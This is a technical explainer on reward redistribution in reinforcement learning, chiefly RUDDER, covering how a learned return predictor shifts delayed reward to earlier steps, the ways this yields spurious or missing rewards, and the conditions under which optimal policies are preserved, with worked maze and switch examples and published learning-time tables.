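# Spurious rewards from learned reward redistribution, and how to detect them

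## How a learned model moves reward to earlier steps

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. In many tasks the reward arrives late. In chess, for example, it comes after the last move, although a move an hour earlier may have decided the game. Reward redistribution can train a second program to forecast the final score from the moves so far, then shift reward from the end of the game to the moves at which the forecast rose. But forecasts can be wrong, and even a good forecast can rely on signs that accompany success without causing it. Some of the reward then goes to steps that did nothing to improve the outcome. An agent that learns from these spurious rewards may pick up useless habits or neglect the actions that matter.

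### Basic terms

The *agent* is the program that learns. At every step it observes a *state*, which is a description of its current situation, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, which is often zero. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and the *return* is the sum of all rewards in an episode. The agent tries to learn a policy with the highest possible expected return.

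Many learning methods estimate the *action value*, or Q-value, which is the expected return after taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. Suppose an agent in a maze must pick up a key, carry it to a locked door and walk through to a treasure worth 100 points, the only reward available. Picking up the key has a high action value if the agent's policy usually leads it to use the key, and a value near zero if the agent then wanders until time runs out. The 100 points are a *delayed reward*, one that arrives many steps after the action that caused it.

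Working out which earlier actions deserve credit for such a reward is the credit-assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky raised in 1961. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) define it as estimating, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome. They show how this differs from finding a good policy with an example in which an agent makes several choices in a row, and the first alone decides whether the return is 1 or 0. After the right first choice, every later action has an action value of 1, even though none of them affects the return. They add that action values measure a statistical correlation between actions and outcomes. This correlation is easier to learn than causal influence, but it holds up less well when the environment changes.

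### Why late rewards slow learning

There are two standard ways of estimating action values, and delay hurts both.

Temporal-difference learning updates the value estimate for each step by moving it a fraction α (the learning rate) of the way towards a target, which is the immediate reward plus the current estimate for the next step. As long as the estimate for the next step is wrong, the target is wrong too, and this systematic error is called bias. A reward at the end of the episode corrects the bias one step further back in each episode. Suppose that all estimates start at zero, that α is 0.1, and that the agent keeps following the same path to a reward of 100. After the first episode, the last step has a value of 10 and every other step still has a value of zero. In the second episode, the value of the step before it rises to 1, and in the third, the value of the step before that rises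 to 0.1. The step ten places before the last gets its first correction in the eleventh episode, and that correction is a billionth of a point.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), which proposed reward redistribution as a general method, proved that this first correction shrinks exponentially with the delay. Eligibility traces, a common remedy, pass each correction back to many earlier steps at once, but they weaken it by a constant factor per step, so it still shrinks exponentially. With the factor of 0.9 used in the paper's experiments, and no discounting of later rewards, about 0.5% of the correction is left after fifty steps.

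Monte Carlo learning avoids the chain by waiting until the episode ends and averaging the returns of all episodes in which the agent took the action. This average is unbiased but has high variance, because each return also includes the effects of chance and the agent's later choices. If single returns have variance σ², the mean of n of them has variance σ²/n, so cutting the typical error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many episodes. Long delays increase σ² because more unrelated events can affect the return.

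Many older methods can also misplace credit, because they use closeness in time as a proxy for cause. Pignatelli and colleagues describe this problem in the maze. Early in training, the agent may pick up the key, make hundreds of irrelevant moves and only then find the treasure by chance. The irrelevant moves are closer to the reward than picking up the key, so they receive more of the credit.

### RUDDER step by step

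RUDDER, short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards", deals with the delay by changing the rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues explain the idea with a person who repairs and sells pocket watches and wants to know whether repairing a particular brand is profitable. The repairer knows the sales price but not the costs, which are a repair bill now and a delivery bill later. If the repairer knew the average delivery cost, they could add it to the repair bill immediately. No future cost would then remain, and the repairer could answer the question by averaging over past repairs.

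Delivery costs, however, depend only partly on the brand. Packing costs do, but other costs come from chance events. *Blog post to RUDDER*, Johannes Brandstetter's plain-language account of the paper he co-wrote, gives the examples of snow, a traffic jam and a flat tyre. A model can learn from the records of completed deliveries that snow and flat tyres go with high costs, and the extra cost can then be assigned to those events. The remaining cost is due to the brand. It varies far less from one watch to the next, so the repairer needs fewer watches to estimate it.

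RUDDER learns from finished episodes, whose returns are already fixed, so predicting the return is an ordinary supervised-learning task with the sequence of states and actions as input and the return as the target. It keeps a small buffer of instructive episodes. In the version for Atari video games, the buffer holds up to 128 samples and favours those with a large prediction error or a return far from the average. Training starts only once the buffer contains at least 32 samples and the agent has encountered more than one return, because a model cannot learn what separates good episodes from bad ones if they all have the same return.

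The *return predictor* is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence one element at a time and stores information in internal cells. Brandstetter argues that an LSTM suits this task because expected returns tend to stay flat for long stretches and jump at a few events. In the maze, the expected return rises when the agent takes the key and again when it opens the door. Between these events, the network only has to retain what it has stored. A network without memory would have to compute the expected return from each image alone.

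During training, the LSTM has to predict the return of the whole episode after every step. The Atari version gives full weight to the squared error of the last prediction, and a tenth of that weight to the average squared error over all steps and to some auxiliary prediction tasks. The last prediction is usually the easiest, because little is left to chance by then, and its errors train the network to store key events from much earlier. Learning the last prediction first seems to matter in practice. The *Blog post to RUDDER* reports that the group first tried and failed to use an LSTM directly as an estimate of future return. On one test task, RUDDER had already found the solution while predictions early in the episode were still too inaccurate for that use. The predictor is also specific to a policy, because it estimates the return that follows from the steps so far if the agent keeps behaving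 as it did in the training episodes.

Each step's *redistributed reward* is the predicted return after that step minus the predicted return before it. The reward is positive if the step raises the prediction, negative if the step lowers it, and zero if the prediction doesn't change. The first step has no earlier prediction to subtract, so it receives its whole prediction. Other methods could also divide a prediction among its inputs, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues discuss two of them, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. They prefer differences because the other two use information from later in the episode, which adds variance to a step's reward. Differences also need only the steps so far, so the agent can receive its new rewards while the game is still running.

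The last prediction seldom equals the actual return, partly because the predictor is imperfect and partly because the outcome may depend on chance. RUDDER therefore adds a *compensation reward* after the last step, equal to the actual return minus the last prediction. Early in training, nobody can tell how much of this difference comes from chance and how much from prediction error.

### A four-step episode

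In an example with invented numbers, the maze's treasure chamber is empty one time in ten, so even an open door is worth only 90 points on average.

| Step | Event | Predicted return after the step | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent walks towards the key | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | The agent takes the key | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | The agent waits in the corridor | 60 | 0 |
| 4 | The agent opens the door | 90 | 30 |
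| End | The treasure is there; the return is 100 | | 10 (compensation) |

The new rewards add up to 100, the same as the original return. The four differences form a telescoping sum, in which every prediction except the last cancels: 20 + (60 − 20) + (60 − 60) + (90 − 60) = 90. In general, if g(t) is the prediction after step t, T is the last step and G is the actual return, the differences add up to g(T), and the compensation reward G − g(T) brings the total to G. If the chamber were empty, the compensation would be −90 and the total 0. Because the return in this maze is either 100 or 0, each prediction is also a chance of success in per cent, and each redistributed reward is the change in that chance.

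Arjona-Medina and colleagues also use a variant that spreads the compensation evenly over all steps. Each of the four steps would then gain 2.5 points in the successful episode and lose 22.5 in the failed one, including the wait in the corridor, which had no part in the failure. If the treasure really is there nine times in ten, these amounts cancel over many episodes (0.9 × 2.5 = 0.1 × 22.5), but they add noise to each episode.

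The total reward is correct whatever the intermediate predictions are. Suppose the predictor wrongly raises its estimate from 60 to 75 during the wait in the corridor. The wait now earns 15 points, the door earns 15 instead of 30, and the sum is still 100. Equal totals, a property known as return equivalence, ensure that the best policies remain the best, but they are not evidence that the reward is on the right steps.

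### Learning from the new rewards

In RUDDER, the agent learns from the redistributed rewards in place of the original ones. Reward shaping, an older technique, instead adds guiding rewards to the original reward and so leaves the delayed part where it was. Standard learning algorithms can use RUDDER's new rewards directly, but the Atari version blends the old and new learning signals according to a quality score for the predictor. The score measures how close the last prediction is to the actual return. If the error is more than a fifth of the largest possible error, the score is zero and the policy learns from the original rewards alone. In the maze, this safeguard would not help against the wrong estimate in the corridor, because the last prediction is 90 whether or not that estimate is wrong.

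When the predictor finds the right steps, learning can be much faster. In Trace-Back, one of the paper's test tasks, the agent makes twenty moves on a 15 by 15 grid. If it moves up and then right, it loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end, for a return of 100. Any other first two moves earn 50 points immediately and nothing later, and the agent's choices from the third move on have no effect on the return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed to reach 90 per cent of the best return, over 100 trials. RUDDER was significantly faster than temporal-difference learning with eligibility traces and three forms of reward shaping, and its advantage grew with the delay. A second task, modelled on the pocket watches, gave a similar result against Monte Carlo learning. The group designed both tasks to expose weaknesses in the competing methods, so the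 results show that redistribution can remove the slowdown caused by delay, but they are weaker evidence of how often it will do so elsewhere.

The most direct of the other ways to spread a return over an episode is to fit per-step rewards whose sum matches the observed return with the least squared error. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) adapts this approach to long episodes. A survey by Pignatelli and colleagues describes several more methods. Temporal value transport stores past steps in an external memory and passes value back to a step when the agent retrieves it. SECRET trains a network to reconstruct an episode's rewards and uses its attention weights, which set how strongly each past step enters the calculation, as credit. Synthetic returns associates earlier states with later rewards and rewards the agent when such a state recurs,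 but it is stable only for a narrow range of settings. Hindsight credit assignment compares an action's probability given the eventual outcome with its probability under the policy alone. According to the survey, methods that decompose the return consistently improve on temporal-difference learning in published experiments, but there is no formal guarantee that their credit is better.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that training their method's LSTM takes extra time, which may not be worthwhile when the reward is not delayed, and that the LSTM has difficulty with very long sequences. They also warn that reward redistribution "may introduce disturbing spurious reward signals".

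## What makes a redistributed reward spurious, and when it misleads

A reward is spurious only in comparison with a correct one, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues define using action values. They prove what an agent gains when a redistribution meets that definition, and what still holds when it doesn't.

### The ideal reward for a step

In a task whose only reward comes at the end of the episode, the ideal redistributed reward for step t is q(t) − q(t−1), where q(t) is the action value at step t under the agent's current policy. RUDDER's rewards have the same form, with predictions in place of the action values. If the predictions in the maze (20, 60, 60 and 90) equal the true action values, the rewards of 20, 40, 0 and 30 are ideal.

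Theorem 2 in the RUDDER paper links these differences to the *expected future reward* κ (kappa), the sum of the redistributed rewards the agent can still expect after the current step. The theorem applies to one particular policy, and to redistributions in which a step's reward depends only on that step and the one before it. Under these conditions, κ is zero after every step exactly when each later step's expected reward is the difference of consecutive action values. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call such a redistribution optimal.

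The maze shows why the later differences in action value sum to zero on average. After the agent takes the key, it opens the door in two episodes out of three, for a return of 90, and fails in the third, for a return of 0, so the expected return is 60. The later differences therefore add up to +30 with probability 2/3 and −60 with probability 1/3, which average to zero. The same is true at every step, because an action value is the average of the action values that can follow it, as long as no reward arrives in between.

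Conversely, if the agent expects no more reward after step t, the rewards up to step t must add up to the whole expected return, q(t). By the same reasoning, the rewards up to step t−1 add up to q(t−1), so the reward at step t must be q(t) − q(t−1).

This standard is useful because an action value is always the expected immediate reward plus κ. When κ is zero, the agent can estimate an action's value just by averaging the rewards it receives immediately after the action, as the watch repairer could average past repairs. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that the task then becomes a contextual bandit problem, in which the agent faces a situation, makes one choice and collects its reward.

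κ measures how far a real predictor is from the ideal. The compensation reward makes the redistributed rewards add up to the actual return, so the agent must still receive whatever part of the expected return it hasn't yet received. After each step, κ is therefore the true action value minus the current prediction. If the predictor wrongly raises its estimate from 60 to 75 during the wait in the corridor, κ after the wait is −15, and the agent will on average lose those 15 points later. If the predictor ignores the key and stays at 20 until the door opens, κ after taking the key is +40.

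### Four faults

A redistributed reward is spurious when it favours a step that does not itself improve the outcome. This can result from a wrong prediction, from luck, or from how the policy that produced the training episodes tended to act after that step. The opposite fault is a missing reward, where a step improves the outcome but receives too little credit.

Reward from *prediction error* differs from the change in the true action value. The 15 points for waiting in the corridor are an example, since waiting doesn't change the agent's expected return. A predictor's error causes this fault only if it changes from one step to the next, as it easily does when a network estimates the return separately from each image. If the estimate is 15 points too high both before and after the wait, the error cancels in the difference and the wait correctly earns nothing.

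*Reward for luck* can occur even when every prediction is right. Suppose the agent walks towards a gate that is randomly open half the time. The expected return is 90 if the gate is open and 30 if it is closed, so it is 60 beforehand. The agent learns whether the gate is open only when it reaches the next state. The next action's reward therefore includes a change of +30 or −30 that the action did not cause.

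Any ideal reward can be split in this way. Let v(t) be the expected return once the agent has reached the state at step t but has not yet chosen an action. Then

q(t) − q(t−1) = [q(t) − v(t)] + [v(t) − q(t−1)].

The first bracket is the action's *advantage*, which is its value compared with the policy's average in that state. The second bracket compares the state the agent reached with what it could expect one step earlier, so it depends on the environment's chance events. The second bracket averages to zero over many episodes, but it may not in a small batch, and the agent may then learn to favour an action that merely coincided with open gates.

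*Reward for later habits* arises because an action value is the return expected if the agent keeps following its current policy. Suppose the policy usually does something useful after one action and rarely does it after another. The first action then receives more reward, even if the agent could have done the useful thing just as well after either. The prediction is correct for the policy that produced the episodes, but it is a poor guide to what a better policy could achieve from the same point.

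A *missing reward* can arise even if the last prediction is perfect. The predictor may read the outcome off a later state, so that the earlier action that caused it earns nothing. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2022) measured how often redistribution misses important steps when training episodes are scarce. In its one-dimensional test task, the agent has to collect a key and then open a chest. An important step counted as detected if its redistributed reward was above the average for the episode. After training on two, five or ten episodes, RUDDER's LSTM detected 46% of the important steps on average. Align-RUDDER, which aligns successful demonstrations as biologists align protein sequences, detected 96%. Ten episodes are very few for a neural network, so the lower figure reflects scarce data more than how RUDDER performs with a full buffer.

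Prediction errors and missing rewards both make κ nonzero, because in both cases the current prediction differs from the true action value. Luck and later habits can affect the redistributed rewards even when κ is zero at every step, so a redistribution can be optimal in RUDDER's sense and still be affected by them.

### Comparing actions in the same state

How much harm a fault does depends on which rewards the agent compares. According to Theorem 3, if the redistribution is optimal, the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s is

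r(s, a) = q(s, a) − ψ(s).

Here q(s, a) is the action value under the original, delayed reward, and ψ(s) is the action value of the previous step, averaged over the ways the agent could have arrived in s. This offset depends on the state but not on the action, because the policy chooses actions based only on the current state. Once the state is known, the action carries no further information about how the agent got there, so the average is the same for every action.

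At the open gate, the offset is 60. Suppose the agent's policy is to walk straight through, which keeps the expected return at 90, and that waiting for a moment would lower it to 80. After the offset is subtracted, walking through earns 30 and waiting earns 20. Waiting lowers the expected return but still earns a positive reward, because the gain from happening to find the gate open is larger than the loss from waiting. An agent that repeats any action that earned a positive reward could therefore learn to wait, while one that compares the two actions in the same state finds that walking through earns 10 points more, which is the true difference.

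Many learning methods make this comparison automatically. Some policies choose actions by rank, and others use a softmax, in which only the differences between values affect the probabilities, so the offset affects neither. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probability of an action based on its results, often subtract a baseline from the rewards in each state to reduce variance, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the offset has an effect similar to that of a baseline. If a different policy gathers the episodes, the agent reaches each state by different routes and the offset changes, but it still doesn't depend on the action.

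The same test applies to prediction errors. If the predictor overrates every action in a state by the same amount, the agent still ranks those actions correctly. But if it overrates waiting at the gate by 15 points and rates walking through correctly, waiting earns 35 and walking through earns 30, so the agent wrongly learns to wait.

However, Theorem 3 preserves only the ranking by action values under the policy for which the redistribution is optimal. Under a better policy, the same actions can rank differently.

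### A constructed example: the switch and the key

This constructed example uses numbers chosen to isolate the effect of later habits. An agent enters a room and sets a switch to green or red. Later, it either takes a key or leaves it. Taking the key adds 10 points and choosing green subtracts 1, and the environment applies both at the end of the episode. The colour remains visible but has no effect on the key. The best plan is to choose red and take the key, for a return of 10. Choosing green and taking the key returns 9.

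The policy that produced the training episodes chooses each colour half the time. It takes the key in 80% of the green episodes and in 20% of the red ones. The action value of green is therefore 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, and that of red is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The mean return is 4.5, which is also the action value of entering the room. The differences between consecutive action values give these rewards:

| Episode | Share of episodes | Entering | Switch | Key decision | Return |
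|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, takes key | 40% | 4.5 | +2.5 | +2 | 9 |
| Green, leaves key | 10% | 4.5 | +2.5 | −8 | −1 |
| Red, takes key | 10% | 4.5 | −2.5 | +8 | 10 |
| Red, leaves key | 40% | 4.5 | −2.5 | −2 | 0 |

Every total is correct, and the expected future reward is zero throughout. After green it is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0, and after red it is 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 2 = 0. The redistribution is therefore optimal in RUDDER's sense. The predictor makes no errors, and the environment contains no chance events. Yet green receives 5 points more than red, although it is 1 point worse. It gets a 6-point bonus because the policy takes the key more often after green, minus the 1 point by which it is worse.

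An agent that treats the immediate reward as the action value chooses green, because +2.5 is higher than −2.5. It then takes the key, because +2 is higher than −8, and gets a return of 9, twice the old average of 4.5. The improvement is expected because choosing the best action according to the current policy's action values never makes a policy worse. But the return is still one point below that of the best plan, and more training on the same redistribution will not close the gap.

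An agent that adds up all the redistributed rewards correctly ranks red above green. After entering the room, red followed by the key earns −2.5 + 8 = 5.5, while green followed by the key earns 2.5 + 2 = 4.5. The 8 points for taking the key after red make up for the penalty on the switch. They are high because the recorded policy seldom took the key after red, not because the key is worth more there.

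Refitting the predictor on episodes from the improved policy removes the fault. The redistributed rewards favour the key after either colour, so suppose the agent now always takes it and still chooses red in one episode out of ten to explore. The mean return is 9.1. The immediate reward is now 9 − 9.1 = −0.1 for green and 10 − 9.1 = +0.9 for red, which favours red. Refitting can work even if the agent does not always take the key. Green looks better only while the policy takes the key over ten percentage points more often after green than after red, because only then does the extra expected return from the key exceed the 1 point lost by choosing green.

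After the refit, taking the key earns nothing and leaving it earns −10. Taking the key earns zero because the predicted return already accounts for the agent taking it, and the comparison between the two actions is still correct. A low reward for an important action is a fault only if the other actions in the same state don't receive correspondingly lower rewards.

Another way to remove the fault is to choose a different standard. According to Patil and colleagues, redistribution aims to give out the differences in an optimal policy's action values as rewards. In the example, the expected return under the optimal policy would be 10 points on entering the room. Red would then earn 0 and green −1, so an agent that considered only immediate rewards would choose correctly from the start. But nobody knows the optimal action values before solving the task, so Patil and colleagues estimate them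 from demonstrations with high returns. Their method scores how closely an episode follows the demonstrations' shared pattern. If the demonstrators had all set the switch to green before taking the key, that pattern would include green, and the habit would earn reward again.

### What equal totals guarantee

Theorem 1 formalizes the argument that spurious rewards cannot lead the agent to the wrong policy if redistribution never changes an episode's total reward. Two reward functions are *return-equivalent* if every policy has the same expected return under both. They are *strictly return-equivalent* if the expected return is also the same for each sequence of states and actions. Redistribution keeps the total reward of each sequence and does not change how often a policy produces that sequence. Every policy therefore keeps its expected return, so the optimal policies stay the same.

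The proof does not assume that the predictor is accurate. The theorem would still hold if random numbers replaced the predictions, provided that a compensation reward corrected the total at the end. Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that "even non-optimal reward redistributions ensure correct learning", although they add that an optimal redistribution makes learning much faster. Their conclusion about learning also depends on exact totals, no discounting, an agent that adds up all its rewards, and a redistribution that stays the same while the agent learns.

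#### Exact totals

RUDDER's compensation reward normally makes the totals exact. The totals may differ from the original returns in single episodes as long as they are right on average for each sequence of states and actions. In the maze, a guaranteed 90 points for opening the door could replace a gamble between 100 and 0 that averages 90. Without compensation, the predictor's last error is added to the total. Suppose the last prediction in the switch example is 1.5 points too high after green and correct after red. Green followed by the key then adds up to 10.5 instead of 9, red followed by the key adds up to 10, and even an agent that sums all its rewards chooses green.

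Practical shortcuts can weaken the guarantee. For Atari games, Arjona-Medina and colleagues cut the episodes into chunks of 512 steps. If a chunk ends before the game does, they use the agent's own estimate of the remaining reward, so the total is only as accurate as that estimate. Patil and colleagues keep the totals exact with a final correction, and they scale their rewards so that this correction averages zero over the demonstrations, but it may not average zero over the agent's own episodes. When an episode differs from the demonstrations, much of its reward may again be delayed until the end.

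#### No discounting

Many reinforcement-learning methods multiply a reward by a discount factor, such as 0.99, for every step of delay. RUDDER's learning methods and the experiments in both papers assume no discounting. With discounting, a reward counts for more when it is moved to an earlier step, so two sequences of rewards with the same total can have different discounted returns.

Suppose that the key comes n steps after the switch, that nothing in between changes the prediction, and that the agent always takes the key. With the redistribution from the table frozen and a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards from the switch onwards are worth:

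- 2.5 + 2 × 0.99ⁿ for green
- −2.5 + 8 × 0.99ⁿ for red

Green is ahead once 6 × 0.99ⁿ falls below 5, which happens when the switch and the key are 19 or more steps apart. The bonus for green arrives at once, undiscounted, while the 8 points that should make up for the penalty on red lose value with every step. Under the original reward, the whole return arrives at the end in both cases, so discounting shrinks 10 and 9 by the same factor and red remains ahead.

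Potential-based reward shaping avoids this problem by including the discount factor in each difference, so the intermediate terms also cancel in the discounted sum. With the simple differences of predictions that RUDDER uses, they cancel only without discounting.

#### An agent that adds up its rewards

Theorem 1 is about the sum of all rewards in an episode, but several of the learning methods that Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose do not compute this sum. In one, the agent uses a running average of the redistributed reward for each action as the action value. Their policy-gradient variant replaces the action value with the reward for the current step. Both methods rely on Theorem 3, which assumes an optimal redistribution and preserves only the ranking under one policy. An agent can therefore follow either method correctly and still choose green.

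Another variant adds up later rewards but multiplies their weight by λ with each step. On a frozen redistribution, this has the same effect as a discount. At λ = 0.9, an agent that always takes the key prefers green once the switch and the key are two steps apart. Arjona-Medina and colleagues derive this variant for optimal redistributions, and the one in the example is optimal.

They also describe a remedy, which is to estimate κ and add it to the immediate reward. This changes nothing on the recorded episodes, because κ is zero there. Once the agent always takes the key, however, κ in its new episodes is +2 after green and +8 after red. The corrected values are then 4.5 for green and 5.5 for red, so the agent switches to red. The zero in Theorem 2 therefore holds only while the policy's behavior stays the same.

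Q-learning, a temporal-difference method, also takes future rewards into account and would find the best plan in this example. But temporal-difference methods rely on the Bellman equation, which links the value of one step to the value of the next and assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and action. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that an optimal redistribution violates this assumption in general, because the ideal reward for a step depends partly on the step before, which the current state may not record. This problem doesn't arise in the switch example because the colour remains visible.

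#### A fixed redistribution

The formal definition of reward redistribution requires a fixed procedure, but RUDDER retrains its predictor as the agent learns, so the redistributed rewards change. Each version of the redistribution preserves the best policies on its own, but a mixture of two versions may not.

In the switch example, suppose the agent remembers the old rewards for the switch (+2.5 for green and −2.5 for red) but has already learned the new reward for taking the key, which is zero after either colour. Its totals from the switch onwards then equal the old switch rewards, so green appears to be 5 points better. If the agent used only the old rewards or only the new ones, red would be 1 point better. The agent can therefore go wrong even though it adds up all its rewards and the predictor was right both times. The mistake disappears once the agent also updates its estimate for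 the switch.

Freezing the redistribution would avoid such mixtures, but it would also keep rewarding old habits. If an agent relies on immediate rewards, the predictor must be updated as the agent's policy improves, but slowly enough for the agent to learn from each version before the next one replaces it.

### From the best policy to the learned policy

Even if all these conditions hold, Theorem 1 identifies the policy an agent should end up with but does not guarantee that the agent will find it in a reasonable time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered this gap in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* when they moved rewards later rather than earlier. They took tasks with immediate rewards, delayed each reward by a set number of steps, and gave out any remaining rewards at the end. In theory, the delay leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

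In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the agent sees a random number at each step and has to identify which of eight intervals contains it. They trained agents for a million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method, and repeated each setting with ten random seeds. The agents scored lower as the reward delay grew. Scores did not decline as steadily in a pole-balancing task, possibly because that task tolerates delays well. The experiment moved rewards to later steps and did not involve a learned predictor, so it does not measure the harm from spurious rewards. It does show that two reward schemes with the same optimal policy can lead to different results after the same amount of training.

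Arjona-Medina and colleagues remark that convergence to an optimal policy is difficult to prove, because learning may settle at a point that is stable against small changes but not optimal. They expected a weaker result, convergence to some stable point, to follow from standard theory.

*Convergence Proof for Actor-Critic Methods Applied to PPO and RUDDER* (Holzleitner, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) gives such a proof. In its version of RUDDER, the agent fits its action values to the immediate redistributed rewards, as the agent that chose green did, while the predictor trains on episodes from the current policy. The proof requires the policy's learning rate to shrink faster than the predictor's, so that the predictor can keep up with the policy. The agent also becomes greedier during training, choosing the action with the highest estimated value more and more often.

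Under these conditions, the policy and the predictor converge to a local minimum of their respective training errors near the starting point. Holzleitner and colleagues state that this "does not imply convergence to an optimal policy". Their proof also assumes that the training errors have a convenient shape near the starting point, and they concede that a fully rigorous justification would need further analysis. They argue that the local minimum will be a good one based on a widely accepted but unproven conjecture that large networks rarely end up in poor minima.

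The switch example suggests how progress could stall. A predictor that is refit as the policy changes will correct its estimate for red only if its data includes red episodes in which the agent takes the key. If the agent has almost stopped choosing red by the first refit, such episodes will be rare, and the old estimate of 2 points for red can persist for a long time. An intervention test that forces the red setting and then lets the improved policy continue would show that red is now worth 10 points.

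## Prediction errors that turn into reward

The predictor in the switch example made no errors. A trained network always makes some, and every change in its error from one step to the next becomes part of a reward. If the prediction g(t) is the true action value q(t) plus an error e(t), the redistributed reward is

g(t) − g(t−1) = [q(t) − q(t−1)] + [e(t) − e(t−1)].

The first bracket is the ideal reward and the second is spurious.

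### How large the spurious part is

Suppose the errors at two neighbouring steps have the same standard deviation s and a correlation of r. The variance of their difference is s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r), so the spurious part of the reward has a standard deviation of s√(2(1 − r)). The table shows this standard deviation for s = 1 point. The last column shows the expected sum of the absolute values of the spurious rewards over 500 steps, assuming normally distributed errors.

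| Correlation r | Spurious reward per step (standard deviation) | Total size over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 564 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 399 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 178 |
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 80 |

When the errors are uncorrelated, the rewards are noisier than the predictions they come from. An error of one point is small in a maze where taking the key earns 40, but over a long episode with few important events, the magnitudes of the spurious rewards can add up to several times the return of 100.

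Spurious rewards also tend to come in pairs of opposite sign. If the prediction is too high only after step t, step t receives too much reward and step t+1 too little, whatever the agent does. If the prediction errors are uncorrelated, the spurious parts of neighbouring rewards have a correlation of −0.5.

Averaging removes only some of this noise. If the error varies from one visit to the next, for example because the background of the image differs, averaging over a hundred visits reduces its standard deviation from 1.41 to 0.14. But a network always gives the same output for the same input. If it overrates waiting in a particular corridor, it does so on every visit until it is retrained, and the agent can learn to wait there.

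### Why RUDDER uses a network with memory

Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the errors of a feedforward network, which has no memory, lead to spurious rewards that hinder learning, and they give three reasons why an LSTM is less prone to them:

- An LSTM learns to store information only when there is strong evidence that the expected return has changed. Otherwise its prediction stays the same and the step earns nothing.
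- It tends to make smaller errors, because it can reuse what it has stored about earlier events.
- Its errors at neighbouring steps are highly correlated, because both predictions rely on the same stored information.

Smaller errors mean a lower s, and the other two reasons mean a higher r, which can matter more. Raising r from 0 to 0.98 cuts the noise to a seventh, and a feedforward network with uncorrelated errors would need errors a seventh as large to match that. These arguments are based on how the two kinds of network work, not on measurements of s and r.

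The design of RUDDER's LSTM supports the argument about storage. The versions for Atari and for the grid worlds have no forget gate, which could erase stored information, and no output gate, which could keep stored information out of the prediction. They do have an input gate i(t), a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the new signal z(t) enters a memory cell, so the cell's content is c(t) = c(t−1) + i(t)z(t). If the prediction is a weighted sum of the cells, the redistributed reward is the same weighted sum of the newly stored amounts i(t)z(t), and it is exactly zero at any step where the network stores nothing.

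In practice, the gate never closes completely. A leak of 0.01 points per step adds up to 5 points over 500 steps if it always has the same sign.

A high correlation between neighbouring errors can also hide a single large error. Suppose the network wrongly treats a flash on the screen as an important event halfway through a 500-step episode, and its prediction is 15 points too high from then on. The correlation is about 0.996 and the root-mean-square spurious reward over all steps is only 0.67 points, but the step with the flash receives all 15 points. A feedforward network would tend to scatter small spurious rewards over many steps, whereas an LSTM may concentrate them on a few, where they look like rewards for key events.

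### Errors during the episode and at its end

An agent that adds up all its rewards is protected from errors in the middle of an episode. From step t onwards, the spurious parts add up to e(T) − e(t−1), because all the errors in between cancel. The compensation reward then removes e(T). This leaves −e(t−1), which was already fixed when the agent chose its action at step t. It raises or lowers the value of every available action by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

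Potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, relies on the same cancellation. It gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. This addition doesn't change which policies are optimal, even if the potentials are wrong. With no discounting, RUDDER's prediction errors act like potentials, except that they can also depend on the action and on earlier steps.

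An agent that judges an action only by its immediate reward lacks this protection, because it receives e(t) with the reward for step t but ignores the later rewards that would cancel it.

Unlike earlier errors, the error at the last step stays in the total if there is no compensation reward, so the agent learns to maximize the last prediction instead of the return. For example, if the maze has a dead end that looks like the treasure chamber, the predictor might expect 95 points there when the true return is 0. With compensation, an episode that ends there earns 95 − 95 = 0. Without it, the episode earns 95, which is more than the 90 points the real door is worth on average, so the dead end becomes the best destination and a better learning algorithm would only find it more reliably.

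An agent can exploit prediction errors even if they are smaller than this and average zero. If it can choose among 100 equally good endings whose predictions have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest prediction will be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, or about 1.5 with ten endings. Retraining the predictor on the agent's new episodes corrects such errors, but only after the agent has started to exploit them.

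### Two grid worlds

Trace-Back, the 20-move task on a 15 by 15 grid, makes prediction errors easy to see because the true expected return is known at almost every step. The first two moves determine the return, and chance alone decides where the agent goes after that. The true expected return is therefore constant over the last 18 moves, so any reward redistributed to them is spurious. If the prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the total absolute spurious reward over these moves is about 20 points when successive errors are uncorrelated and about 3 points when their correlation is 0.98.

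The table gives the learning times Arjona-Medina and colleagues measured on this task, in mean episodes over 100 trials. The delay is the episode length in moves, and the grid grows with it, reaching 15 by 15 at a delay of 20. Q(λ) is Q-learning with eligibility traces. Look-back advice is a form of reward shaping whose potentials also depend on actions. The two shaping rows show results for the best of three potential functions.

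| Method | Delay 6 | Delay 10 | Delay 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | 996 | 1,186 | 1,049 |
| Look-back advice | 4,036 | 10,982 | 35,852 |
| Original reward shaping | 11,397 | 37,033 | 170,455 |
| Q(λ) | 14,720 | 44,017 | 186,874 |

At a delay of 20, RUDDER learned about 178 times as fast as Q(λ). As the delay increased, RUDDER's learning time barely changed, while Q(λ)'s grew almost thirteenfold.

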